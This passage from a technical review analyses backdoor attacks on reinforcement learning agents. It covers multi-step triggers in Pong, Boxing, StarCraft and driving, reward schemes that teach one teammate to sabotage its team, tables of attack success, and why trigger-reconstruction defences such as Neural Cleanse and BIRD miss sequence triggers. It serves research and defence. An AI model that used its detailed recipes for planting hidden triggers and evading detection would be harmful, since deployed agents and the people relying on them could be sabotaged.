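The victim's own learning algorithm then creates the backdoor. Suppose the victim loses one point by standing idle for four moves in Boxing, and the opponent gives away five points about ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, those five points are worth about 4.5 when the victim decides, so idling after the trigger gains it about 3.5 points. The researchers trained the opponent's losing policy against players that were trying to score as little as possible, so that it could give points away to any victim.

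The main experiments used a 3% chance of starting the trigger. The abstract describes this as poisoning 3% of the training experience, but the published algorithm applies this chance at every step of normal play. A trigger would then start about every 40 steps, and trigger moves would make up about a tenth of training, not counting the time spent on rewards.

### How much of a game goes on triggering?

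After training, any opponent that knows the trigger can use it. A small additional network chooses when to use it and is trained with a penalty for each use. The paper measures the attacker's effort as the trigger proportion, the share of time steps that the opponent spends on trigger moves. In a game of 1,000 steps, a proportion of 10% means 100 trigger moves, or 25 four-move triggers. If 91% of them work and each produces four bad moves, the victim makes about 91 bad moves.

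The table gives the victim's average score at different trigger proportions. The victims are LSTM policies trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | Trigger success | Score at 0% | At 5% | At 10% | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 48.0% | 14.1 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 91.3% | 82.6 | 75.1 | 67.9 | 30.7 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 83.2% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

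The abstract's figures, a success rate above 90% and a loss of 80% of the score, are the attack's strongest results. Of twelve combinations of game, algorithm and network, only Boxing with this type of victim had a success rate above 90%. The large losses in score also require the opponent to spend 30% of its time on the trigger. When it spent 10%, the Boxing score fell by only 18%.

The success rates are far above chance, at least in Surround, where the victim made four idle moves in a row only 0.7% of the time against a normal opponent. In Boxing, the researchers also planted a backdoor with the BACKDOORL method, limiting it to 3% of the training games. This backdoor succeeded 93.6% of the time, barely more than SCAB, even though BACKDOORL requires full control of training. Poisoning 10% of the games had done little in the ants' race, but 3% was presumably enough here because the victim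 had to learn only four idle moves.

The Pong experiments include the control that BACKDOORL lacks. These victims have no memory beyond the ten frames they receive.

| Chance of starting a trigger in training | Trigger success | Score with no triggers | Score at 30% triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean agent) | n/a | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| 1% | 33.4% | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 2% | 34.7% | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 3% | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
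| 5% | 55.4% | 12.2 | 10.5 |

A clean agent scored slightly better against an opponent that kept pausing, so the pauses alone don't explain the damage. The attack was well hidden only at 1% and 2%, where the victim's ordinary score almost matched the clean agent's. At 5%, the victim lost about a third of its ordinary score, and an owner who knew how well a clean agent scores would notice. The paper reports no noticeable difference between clean and attacked training at the 1% setting. But by its own figures, Surround games lasted 1,837 steps on average in attacked training and 1,241 in clean training, with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

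### Which moves work as a trigger?

Repeated moves worked much better as triggers than mixed ones. In Pong, when the backdoor was meant to make the victim move down three times, three upward moves by the opponent succeeded 65.1% of the time, while up-up-down and down-idle-up each succeeded 14.5% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the larger visible changes that repeated moves produce. It doesn't report how often the victim moves down three times anyway, so 14.5% may be little better than chance. Individual figures also seem unreliable, because the paper lists the success rate for three idle moves triggering three downward ones as 67.3% in one table and 39.7% in another.

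The researchers also compared triggers of four and eight idle moves in Surround. Doubling the trigger's length raised its success rate from 83.2% to 86.5% but reduced the damage. With 10% of the time spent triggering, the victim scored 7.2 instead of 4.5, because an eight-move trigger fits into the same time half as often. Doubling the length of the victim's response, rather than the trigger's, lowered the success rate to 67.4%.

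The attack also worked in a four-player version of Pong, though only about 40% of the time. A teammate can plant the backdoor there by punishing the victim whenever it ignores the trigger. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, the trigger succeeded 78.0% of the time, but the backdoor was poorly hidden because the victim's ordinary score fell from −24.4 to −42.7.

Further training against normal opponents again had a limited effect. After 128,000 extra steps, the trigger's success rate in Surround fell from 83.2% to 69.5%. When the opponent spent 30% of the time triggering the backdoor, the victim scored 3.1 points, up from 0.7 but far below the 9.4 it scored without triggers.

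The owner may benefit more from inspecting the supplied opponent than from retraining the victim. The opponent must keep a running count of its own reward and switch between four modes, which is slightly more than an ordinary neural network can do, so the owner could find an explicit switch by reading its code. Wang and colleagues used imitation learning to remove this kind of evidence from their victim.

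## Do movement triggers work in teams and in traffic?

Movement triggers have worked in simulated team battles and in simulated traffic. The attacker steers one unit or car through a short series of positions around the victim, so the trigger depends on both position and movement. In the strategy game StarCraft, such a trigger made one soldier desert its team of eight, and the team's win rate fell from over 90% to under 10%. In traffic, it made a recurrent driving policy crash almost every time. A later driving attack uses the paths of two cars as its trigger, but most of the policies it targets seem to have no memory, so they probably respond to the arrangement of the cars at a single moment.

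### Positions and moves in one definition

Yu and Liu defined this kind of trigger for driving, and Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reused the definition for StarCraft almost unchanged. A trigger that covers the last $n$ steps has two parts:

$$\mathcal{T} = (\Psi, \zeta), \qquad \zeta = (a_{t-n+1}, \dots, a_t).$$

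$\Psi$ is a logical formula that joins conditions with "and", "or" and "if-then-else", as in the cloud-scheduling attack. Each condition compares the attacker's position at one step with the victim's. In traffic, the conditions can also cover speed and lane. $\zeta$ lists the moves that take the attacker from one position to the next. The victim observes only the attacker's position at each step, not this list, so the policy has to learn $\Psi$ rather than $\zeta$.

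The StarCraft trigger lasts five steps. An enemy soldier stays east of the backdoored soldier, no more than 0.1 units north or south of it, and moves back and forth.

| Step | Enemy's distance to the east | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 to 9.0 | west |
| 2 | 6.1 to 6.3 | east |
| 3 | 8.8 to 9.0 | west |
| 4 | 6.1 to 6.3 | east |
| 5 | 8.8 to 9.0 | trigger complete |

The enemy is in the same place at steps 1, 3 and 5, so only a policy with memory can tell the end of the trigger from its beginning. The trigger is therefore a clearer example of a sequence trigger than the motionless opponent in BACKDOORL.

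The trigger also depends on what the victim does, because the distances are relative. If the backdoored soldier moves partway through the sequence, the distances will probably leave their narrow ranges, and the attacker will have to start again. The victim also has to see the attacker throughout, but agents with a limited view can't always observe one another (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*).

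### How the team learns

Earlier attacks on teams used instant triggers. The best known is MARNet (Chen, Zheng and Gong, 2022). According to *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), MARNet plants a backdoor in every agent on the team, and any agent that observes the trigger immediately takes a bad action. Some of MARNet's triggers are patterns that the environment could produce by itself, and others are patterns that it never would. Another attack, One4all, needs only one backdoored agent. Its trigger is the distance between agents, which a single observation can show.

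Yu, Yan and Liu also backdoor a single agent, but with the five-step trigger. They tested it on teams trained with two standard methods, VDN and QMIX. In both, each agent $i$ has its own Q-network, which estimates the value $Q_i$ of each action $a_i$ from the agent's own history of observations $\tau_i$. The difficulty is that the game pays a single reward to the whole team. VDN (short for value-decomposition networks) assumes that the team's value is the sum of the individual values:

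$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau_i, a_i).$$

Training adjusts all the networks together until this sum predicts the team's return. Suppose one soldier values attacking at 5 and retreating at 3, while another values attacking at 4 and retreating at 4.5. If each picks its own highest-valued action, they reach the best total, 9.5, without consulting each other.

QMIX replaces the sum with a further network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, subject to one rule:

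$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, so each agent can still choose its own actions. The team needs the combining network only during training. In the game, each soldier acts on its own observations and memory, and the design gives the others no way to check whether it has started working against the team.

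The agents are recurrent, with a layer of 64 gated recurrent units (GRUs) in each network. A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM that keeps its memory in one vector. But neither StarCraft paper includes a memoryless team for comparison or a test with an enemy that makes only the first two moves, so the agents could have learned to respond to only part of the sequence.

### Rewarding one agent for harming the rest

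The attacker starts with a well-trained team and retrains one member while leaving the others fixed. In 5% of training games, the simulator looks for an enemy that already meets the trigger's first condition, moves it through the sequence, then returns it to the game's own controller. For the next 20 steps, the backdoored agent receives a different reward.

One part of this reward inverts the team's reward $R$. If $R$ ranges from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$, the agent receives $R_{\max} + R_{\min} - R$. This generalizes the $1 - r$ used in the scheduling attack, where rewards ran from 0 to 1. The inverted rewards stay within the usual range, which limits the damage to the agent's ordinary play.

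The other part, $I$, pays the agent for misleading its teammates. To calculate it, the simulator plays the same moment twice:

1. The backdoored agent takes the action that a clean agent would take, and the simulator records what each teammate does next.
2. The simulator rewinds by one step and also restores the agents' hidden states.
3. The backdoored agent takes its own action instead, while its teammates repeat their first actions.
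4. $I$ is the number of teammates whose next action differs between the two versions, rescaled to the range of $R$.

The teammates' policies are fixed, so the agent can change their behaviour only by changing what they see. The complete reward is

$$r = (1-\lambda)(R_{\max} + R_{\min} - R) + \lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance. If the team's reward runs from 0 to 10, a step that normally earns 8 is now worth 2. If three of seven teammates also change their next action, $I$ is about 4.3, and the agent receives about 3.1 when $\lambda = 0.5$.

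### Results with eight soldiers a side

Yu, Yan and Liu define attack success as the relative drop in the team's win rate, not as the share of triggers that work. They define the loss of clean performance as the relative drop in win rate when no trigger appears.

| $\lambda$ | VDN: attack success | VDN: clean loss | QMIX: attack success | QMIX: clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 3.8% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
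| 0.2 | 90.6% | 4.8% | 82.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 3.7% | 90.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 68.6% | 2.7% | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 13.2% | 1.7% | 11.2% | 1.8% |

A clean VDN team won 95.6% of its games. In the best result, with 91.6% attack success and a 3.7% clean loss, the backdoored team therefore won about 8% of games with the trigger and 92% without it. The bottom row shows that distracting teammates achieves little by itself. An agent can change its teammates' next moves without making those moves worse, and a reward based only on $I$ doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

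In the game that Yu, Yan and Liu describe in detail, the backdoored soldier left the fighting after the trigger but stayed within sight of its team. Two teammates stopped attacking or moved to worse positions. Clean teams win by concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, and this team stopped doing so. All seven clean soldiers died, and then the backdoored one died too.

The enemy's odd movements can hardly explain the defeat, since the enemy isn't shooting during the four moves it spends pacing back and forth. It is harder to rule out a simpler explanation, that a team of eight facing eight equal opponents might often lose if one soldier merely walked away. The paper doesn't report how a team of seven would do, so it is unclear how much the misled teammates contribute to the defeat. The effect also lasts for most of the battle. In the example, it ran from step 11 to step 30, and a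 comparable clean game was over by step 31.

### What BLAST adds

BLAST extends the 2024 attack to smaller teams, another game and MAPPO. MAPPO is a team version of the PPO algorithm in which one network evaluates the whole team's situation during training. The agents again have GRU layers. The smaller StarCraft teams have either three soldiers of one type or five soldiers of two types. The table shows the share of games won.

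| Team | Method | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 soldiers | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 soldiers | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8 soldiers | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3 soldiers | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3 soldiers | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3 soldiers | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 soldiers | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
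| 5 soldiers | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 soldiers | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

The attack worked on all nine teams, but less well on those trained with MAPPO, whose win rate in normal play also fell more. The team of three was the most vulnerable to one member deserting, and when trained with VDN or QMIX it never won after the trigger.

BLAST also replaces the upside-down reward. Fang and colleagues recorded many games, found the step with the lowest team reward and took what each soldier observed next as a picture of failure. The backdoored agent then earns more the closer its teammates' observations come to this picture:

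$$r^{FS} = -\sum_{i \neq k} \lVert \hat{o}_{i,t+1} - o_i^{\text{fail}} \rVert.$$

Here $k$ is the backdoored agent, $\hat{o}_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ observes after the agent's action, and $o_i^{\text{fail}}$ is the observation that represents failure for that teammate. In StarCraft, this method may not find a real failure. The team earns points for damage, kills and victory, and nothing for losing, so every step without damage ties for the lowest reward, including the opening steps before the armies meet. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they choose among tied steps.

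With the eight-soldier VDN team, attack success rose from 91.6% in the 2024 paper to 96.7%, but part of this gain may be chance. When $\lambda = 1$, both papers use the same reward, based only on misleading teammates, yet their success rates are 13.2% and 16.4%. The five-point gain isn't much larger than this three-point difference between two versions of the same experiment.

The other game is Pursuit, in which eight agents try to surround ten fleeing ones. The trigger is a fleeing agent moving west, south, east and north. This returns it to where it started, so recognising the trigger again requires memory. Fang and colleagues show that the team's reward falls after the trigger but give no success rate. Most of the clean pursuers didn't recover as soon as the backdoor switched off after 40 steps, because the backdoored agent had led some of them to the wrong places.

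### Another car's manoeuvre

In the driving attack, the victim is a car that observes the position, speed and heading of itself and up to six other cars. Its policy also receives its last action and reward, and a GRU layer combines all these inputs with its memory. The policy then chooses to speed up, slow down, change lane to the left or right, or carry on.

Training normally rewards speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, and penalizes crashes. After the trigger, the attacker's reward function replaces the normal one for a limited time and rewards crashing and getting close to the car ahead. During training, each run had a 30% chance of including the attack, if the simulator found a suitable car to take over.

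The recurrent policy crashed after 98.5% to 100% of triggers. The table shows what the attacker's car did, how soon the victim crashed (presumably in seconds) and how often the policy crashed in ordinary runs.

| Scenario | Attacker's manoeuvre | Time to crash | Ordinary crash rate, backdoored | Ordinary crash rate, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trigger 1 | Moves in front of the victim at 25 m/s, holds, moves back and slows to 20 m/s | 2.6 | 4% | 4% |
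| Highway, trigger 2 | Speeds up to 30 m/s, moves in front, slows to 25 m/s, moves back and slows to 20 m/s | 2.3 | 2% | 4% |
| Two-way road | Two cars ahead: speeds up to 16 m/s, holds, slows to 8 m/s | 4.4 | 4% | 4% |
| Roundabout | Moves to the inner lane at 14 m/s, holds, moves back and slows to 9 m/s | 1.8 | 24% | 20% |

The backdoor reduced the ordinary reward by at most 3.1%. The roundabout is the least realistic test, because even without a backdoor the car crashes there in one run out of five, which is too often for a real car.

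A car that cuts in and brakes could cause a crash even without a backdoor, and Yu and Liu don't report how a clean policy responds to these manoeuvres. Their memoryless policy serves as a substitute. It rarely crashed after the same manoeuvres on the highway and the two-way road, so the recurrent policy's crashes there must come from what it learned.

Some of the manoeuvres are less ordinary than the paper suggests. One step seems to last about a second, because the paper equates the two when the attacker's car holds its speed on the roundabout. If so, highway trigger 2 requires a car to go from below 22 m/s to above 29.5 m/s in about a second, more than twice the acceleration of a typical family car. On the two-way road, the attacker's car brakes from above 15.8 m/s to below 8.2 m/s in the same time, which is close to an emergency stop. A monitor that logs extreme acceleration or braking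 in nearby cars would record both triggers, but also real emergencies.

### Scoring the paths of several cars

Chen et al. use the paths of two or more cars as the trigger. In the main example, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side, and the victim then swerves left. The attacker supplies some of the training data but doesn't control the training. The agents train offline, on a fixed set of recorded drives, and 10% of these drives contain the trigger. In those drives, the attacker replaces the victim's action with the harmful one and gives it a high reward.

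Working out exact paths for several cars by hand is laborious, so Chen et al. describe the result they want in temporal logic and let a program search for paths that achieve it. Unlike the formulas in the scheduling attack, theirs do use the operators "eventually" and "always". There are three conditions, each for a region of the road and a time window:

- **Reach:** the car is inside the region at some moment in the window.
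- **Avoid:** the car is never inside the region during the window.
- **Stay:** the car is inside the region throughout the window.

For two cars passing together, each car must reach its own square ahead of the victim within its time window. The program gives each attacking car a starting position and a speed between 20 and 50 mph, steers it with simple driving rules, and scores the resulting path. A positive score means the path meets the condition, and a higher score means it does so more precisely. If the score is zero or negative, the program randomly changes the starting position and speed and tries again.

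Chen et al. leave the calculation of the score to an existing software tool. The usual method in this kind of logic starts from $d(t)$, the car's distance to the edge of the region at time $t$, counted as positive inside and negative outside:

$$\text{reach} = \max_t d(t), \qquad \text{stay} = \min_t d(t), \qquad \text{avoid} = \min_t \big(-d(t)\big).$$

When several conditions must all hold, the overall score is the lowest of their individual scores. Suppose one car drives through the centre of its one-unit-wide square, and the other never gets closer than three units to its own. Their scores are 0.5 and −3, so the pair scores −3 and the search continues.

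### Results on five driving agents

Chen et al. tested five offline training methods on easy, medium and hard roads. BC is behavioural cloning, the imitation method from BACKDOORL, and BC-safe is the same method trained only on safe drives. BCQ keeps its actions close to those in the data, and COptiDICE restrains its estimates of future reward. CDT is a safety-oriented version of the Decision Transformer. The table shows how often the backdoored agents failed to reach their destination, first without the trigger and then with it.

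| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
| BC-safe | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| CDT | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

Only COptiDICE failed every time. On the hard roads, BC failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it, so the backdoor apparently didn't work there. BCQ lost much of its ordinary ability on those roads. A clean version never failed, but the backdoored one failed in 37% of runs without a trigger. Restricting the data to safe drives gave BC-safe no protection, because the poisoned drives were short and counted as safe.

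### Do these agents remember the paths?

None of the five agents appears to be recurrent. Chen et al. define the policy as a function of the current state and mention no recurrent layer, and the standard versions of BC, BC-safe, BCQ and COptiDICE have no memory. CDT can use a window of past steps, but the paper doesn't give the window's length. CDT also reacted to the trigger less reliably than COptiDICE, so there is no sign that seeing more of the path helped the attack. Chen et al. attribute CDT's resistance to randomness in how it chooses actions.

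The other four agents have no memory and act only on the current observation, a list of 259 numbers. Most of these are laser-scanner distances to whatever surrounds the car within 50 metres. The rest describe the car itself and its route, and the list includes no speeds for other cars. When two cars have just passed together, the scanner shows two objects at similar distances ahead, one on each side. For these four agents, that arrangement is an instant trigger, although the attackers need several seconds of coordinated driving to produce it.

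The results for one of the three trigger patterns also fit this reading. In that pattern, a car brakes suddenly ahead of the victim on the left while another overtakes. A single set of distances can't show braking, because braking is a change of speed. On COptiDICE, this pattern was the least effective, with failure rates of 90%, 73% and 56% on the three road types, compared with 100% on all three for two cars passing together. Chen et al. attribute the gap to the pattern's greater complexity, which may also be true.

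Chen et al. also wanted the backdoor to respond only when the two cars passed at 60 mph, but it responded at anything from 25 to 80 mph. Adding examples of cars passing at other speeds, with instructions to drive normally, didn't help. If the agent has no memory and receives no speeds, this is because it can't tell fast cars from slow ones when they reach the same positions. Chen et al. call for more research into the role of speed.

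### When only one car passes

A backdoor trained on two cars passing together also made the agent swerve when only one passed, because the two situations look much alike to the agent. Chen et al. therefore added drives that almost matched the trigger to the training data, as many as there were poisoned drives, and left the victim's actions in the added drives correct.

They then replayed near misses and counted how often the victim failed to reach its destination. Without the additional training, it failed in 78% to 100% of runs. With it, failures in the two-car passing pattern fell from 100% to 0% on easy roads, 9% on medium ones and 11% on hard ones. Clean agents failed in 23% of ordinary runs on medium roads and 18% on hard ones, so the remaining failures are no more frequent than normal driving errors. The training didn't weaken the response to the real trigger.

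A policy can tell one passing car from two using a single set of distances, which is probably why near-miss training worked here but not for speed. In general, such training can teach a policy only the distinctions that its observations and memory allow.

The test was fairly easy, though. It reused the starting positions and speeds from the training examples, and it counted a drive as a near miss only if it scored −15 or lower, which on the usual calculation means that a car stayed at least 15 units away from its square. Closer misses, scoring between −15 and 0, were in neither training nor testing. When Chen et al. moved the limit to −10 to include some of them, the real trigger became less reliable, and failures after two cars passed together dropped from 100% to 91%. Yang et al. described the same trade-off between false firings and missed triggers for their grid agent.

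Near-miss training can't stop the backdoor from activating when ordinary drivers happen to produce the real trigger. To estimate how often this happens, Chen et al. searched recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006, and found that about 0.13% of passing events matched the two-car pattern. If other cars pass the victim 20 times an hour, the trigger will occur about once in 38 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving for an hour a day, would swerve without warning about 26 times a day. A single passing car also worked as a trigger, and made COptiDICE fail in every run, but ordinary traffic would set it off constantly. Requiring two cars makes accidental activation much rarer, but still far too common for the backdoor to stay hidden in a large fleet.

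## Can a sequence trigger be reconstructed one observation at a time?

A buyer who suspects a backdoor can look for its trigger by optimising an input until the policy misbehaves, which is called trigger reconstruction. This method can find a patch in a picture, because the patch sets off the backdoor by itself. A search that changes only one observation can't find a true sequence trigger, because the backdoor activates only if the policy has already received the earlier steps. Optimising a whole sequence removes this limit but creates other problems.

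### How Neural Cleanse finds a patch

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues describe the standard method for reconstructing a trigger, developed for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut, because a small sticker is enough to make a backdoored network label pictures of every other kind "speed limit sign", while a clean network would require a large change. The defender needs the trained network and a set of clean, correctly labelled pictures.

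The search starts by picking one label $y$ as the attacker's possible target. It then looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that together change each picture $x$ into

$$x'_{ij} = (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}.$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and at 1 the pattern replaces it completely. The optimiser adjusts both to minimise

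$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}.$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ gives the changed pictures the label $y$. The second is the size of the mask, so minimizing it favors small patches. During the search, the method adjusts $\lambda$ so that the same patch still produces the label $y$ on more than 99% of the pictures.

Neural Cleanse repeats this for every label and then checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the others. It takes the median patch size and the median distance from that median, known as the MAD, and calculates

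$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

A label counts as infected if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2. Suppose five labels need patches of 95, 100, 104, 110 and 12 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 5, so the last label has an index of about 12.

All six backdoored networks in the experiments had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had one below 2. The reconstructed patches were often much smaller than the real ones. For one face-recognition network, the real trigger covered 576 pixels and the reconstruction 171. For another, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstruction 311, in a different part of the picture. These networks had learned a looser trigger than the one the attacker used.

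However, a small change that forces a label isn't necessarily a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody attacked. In one case the reconstruction looked like an aeroplane, so the network's label, "airplane", was reasonable. The method can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real patch.

False alarms of this kind are a bigger problem for control policies. If a tester replaces every reading of the tank's level with 20%, a sound controller will pump at full speed. The replacement looks like a trigger that works on all inputs, but full pumping is the right response to a nearly empty tank. A test for control policies therefore has to check whether the forced action does harm.

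### The first test on a control policy

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that played Atari games, then tried defences made for classifiers. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the latest frame. In the targeted version of the attack, when the patch was present, the agent earned a reward of 1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the trained agents take the chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, one of these agents lost a life after an average of 24 steps with the patch in view, compared with 723 for a clean agent.

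Two of the defences examine the training data, which the buyer of a finished policy doesn't have. Neural Cleanse needs only the policy and some sample observations, and treats each action as a label. On the targeted Breakout agent, it produced a patch close to the real trigger. The paper's abstract says that existing defences are not effective for reinforcement learning, which is too strong for this case.

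Neural Cleanse failed on the untargeted version, in which the patch makes the agent act at random. No single action is the target, so the search returned four unrelated patterns, one for each action in the game. According to Kiourti and colleagues, the known defences also all require a list of separate outputs, and a policy that can set a pump to any speed has no such list.

They judged the successful reconstruction by eye, and a later measurement was less favourable. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) scored Neural Cleanse's reconstructions for targeted patches at 0.30 in Breakout and 0.27 in Pong, where 1 is a perfect match. The outlier test is also unreliable with so few actions. If a clean Breakout agent needs patches of 80, 99, 101 and 102 pixels for its four actions, the first has an anomaly index of 9 only because the other three are close together.

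### Why no single observation is enough

TrojDRL's trigger is instant, so these failures have nothing to do with memory. A sequence trigger adds a more basic obstacle. The action of a recurrent policy depends on the current observation $o_t$ and on the hidden state $z_{t-1}$ left by the earlier steps:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_t, z_{t-1}).$$

One-step reconstruction keeps $z_{t-1}$ fixed and optimises $o_t$. Suppose the trigger has $n$ steps and the hidden state records that the policy has matched $k_{t-1}$ of them so far. One more observation can raise the count by at most one:

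$$k_t \leq k_{t-1} + 1.$$

The backdoor switches on when the count reaches $n$. From a clean hidden state, where the count is 0, a single observation can raise it only to 1. If $n$ is 2 or more, the search has no solution, whichever optimiser it uses.

The tank's toy trigger is the sequence middle, high, high, middle, so a tester who tries each possible level on a freshly started controller will never set off the backdoor.

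The tester could instead run the controller for a while, save its hidden states and test each of them. If low, middle and high readings are equally likely, the count stands at 3 on one step in 27, and any middle reading then completes the trigger. Neural Cleanse would still miss the trigger, because it looks for a change that works on over 99% of samples, and a middle reading works on less than 4% of the saved states. The tester would have to examine each hidden state separately. Even that fails for rarer triggers. With six readings and twenty equally likely levels, the hidden state is one step from completion only once in $20^5$ (3.2 million) steps, which is about once a year for the tank.

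Applying the same change to the victim's observations at every step works for some triggers. It could imitate an opponent that stands still, because such an opponent looks much the same from one step to the next. The tank trigger requires the level to rise and fall, which a constant reading never does. A constant change also can't reproduce the cloud-scheduling triggers, because it cancels out of the differences they test.

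If the optimiser could also choose the hidden state, the search would be easier but the result would be hard to interpret. Even a clean controller has hidden states that lead to full pumping, for example after a long fall in the level. The optimiser might also choose a hidden state that no series of readings can produce.

### Optimising a whole sequence

The obvious repair is to optimise all the observations together. If $F$ is the rule by which the network updates its memory and $a^*$ is the suspected action, the search becomes

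$$\min_{x_1, \dots, x_n} \ell\big(a^*, \pi(x_n, z_{n-1})\big), \qquad z_k = F(x_k, z_{k-1}).$$

With access to the network's parameters, a tester can calculate how each reading affects the final action and adjust all the readings at once. The counting argument no longer rules out success, because the adjusted sequence can raise the count to $n$.

The tester doesn't know $n$, so it makes sense to guess high, because a sequence that is too long can still contain the trigger, with harmless readings before it, while one that is too short can't. But each extra step adds variables to the search. Yu and Liu's driving policy receives 49 numbers per step, seven for each of seven cars, so a ten-step search must adjust 490 numbers.

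The search may also get no useful signal until most of the sequence is right. Suppose each matching reading adds 0.3 to a stored value $c$, and the tank controller pumps at full speed with probability

$$P = 0.01 + 0.99\,\sigma\big(s(c - 1.05)\big).$$

The 0.01 stands for ordinary occasions when the controller would pump at full speed anyway, and $s$ sets how sharply the backdoor switches on. The table compares a sharp switch ($s = 20$) with a gradual one ($s = 5$).

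| Readings matched | Full pumping, sharp switch | Full pumping, gradual switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 1.01% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 33% |
| 4 | 95% | 68% |

With the sharp switch, the first two correct readings barely change the chance of full pumping, so the optimiser gets almost no signal to keep them and has to find three of the four readings more or less by luck. With the gradual switch, every correct reading noticeably raises the chance of full pumping, so the optimiser can build up the trigger one reading at a time.

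The optimiser can also choose sequences that the environment can't produce. It might find that readings of 3%, 97% and 3% make the controller pump at full speed, but no real tank fills and empties within twenty seconds. A clean network may respond just as strangely to such readings, because they never occurred in training. For a tank, the tester can easily limit how far the level moves between steps. In a contest between robots, each observation depends on the bodies and earlier moves of both players, so it is more practical to search over the opponent's actions and compute the observations with a simulator.

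The search also requires knowing what misbehaviour to look for. Many of the sequence attacks train the policy to earn a low reward rather than to take one fixed action. A backdoored scheduler, for example, sends each job to a badly chosen machine, which varies with the queues at the time.

### Do real networks respond to partial triggers?

Real networks may be closer to the gradual switch than to the sharp one. Guo et al. (2022), in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the PolicyCleanse paper, studied agents with backdoors triggered by an opponent. They found that ordinary actions similar to the trigger also made these agents perform badly, a property they call trigger smoothness. The undersized patches from Neural Cleanse suggest the same for images, since a third of the original patch or less was enough to trigger the backdoor.

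An agent might accept a slightly different pose at every step and still require all 25 steps. A smooth response to small changes in the moves helps a search correct a sequence that is nearly right, but the search can get that far only if the agent also responds to partial sequences.

Attackers have reason to prefer a backdoor that switches on sharply, because false activations would soon make the owner suspicious. In the table, three accidental matches set off the gradual backdoor about a third of the time. Training against near misses reduces these false activations, as it did for the driving agents that swerved when only one car passed. It presumably also removes the partial responses that would guide a search for the trigger.

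### BIRD: looking for inputs that the policy overvalues

Two later methods take the rewards into account and, according to their papers, also cover triggers made by an opponent. The first, *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), relies on a by-product of training, the value network, which many reinforcement learning methods train alongside the policy to predict future reward. If the attacker rewards the agent for misbehaving when the trigger is present, this network learns to predict high rewards whenever the trigger appears.

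BIRD therefore looks for a change $\Delta$ to the observations that makes the predicted value as high as possible:

$$\max_{\Delta} \sum_s \rho(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s + \Delta)\, Q(s + \Delta, a).$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$, and $Q$ is the value network's estimate for action $a$. Penalties keep the change small and compact, like a patch. The method then applies the change at every step of some test runs and measures the agent's actual reward. A change that raises the predicted value should not lower a clean agent's reward, but a backdoored agent's reward collapses even as the prediction rises. BIRD reports a backdoor if the reward falls by at least 90% of the largest difference possible in the environment.

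This check solves the problem of the nearly empty tank because it measures damage instead of forced actions, but the defender needs the policy, its value network and a clean environment to run it in. To remove the backdoor, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and then retrains the policy.

BIRD still searches one observation at a time. It can choose a different change for each state, but the change can't depend on what happened before. Its tests on opponent triggers used the attack from BACKDOORL, with the trigger moves at the start of each game. A single observation can often reveal such a trigger, so BIRD could succeed on these tests even if it can't find a trigger that depends on order.

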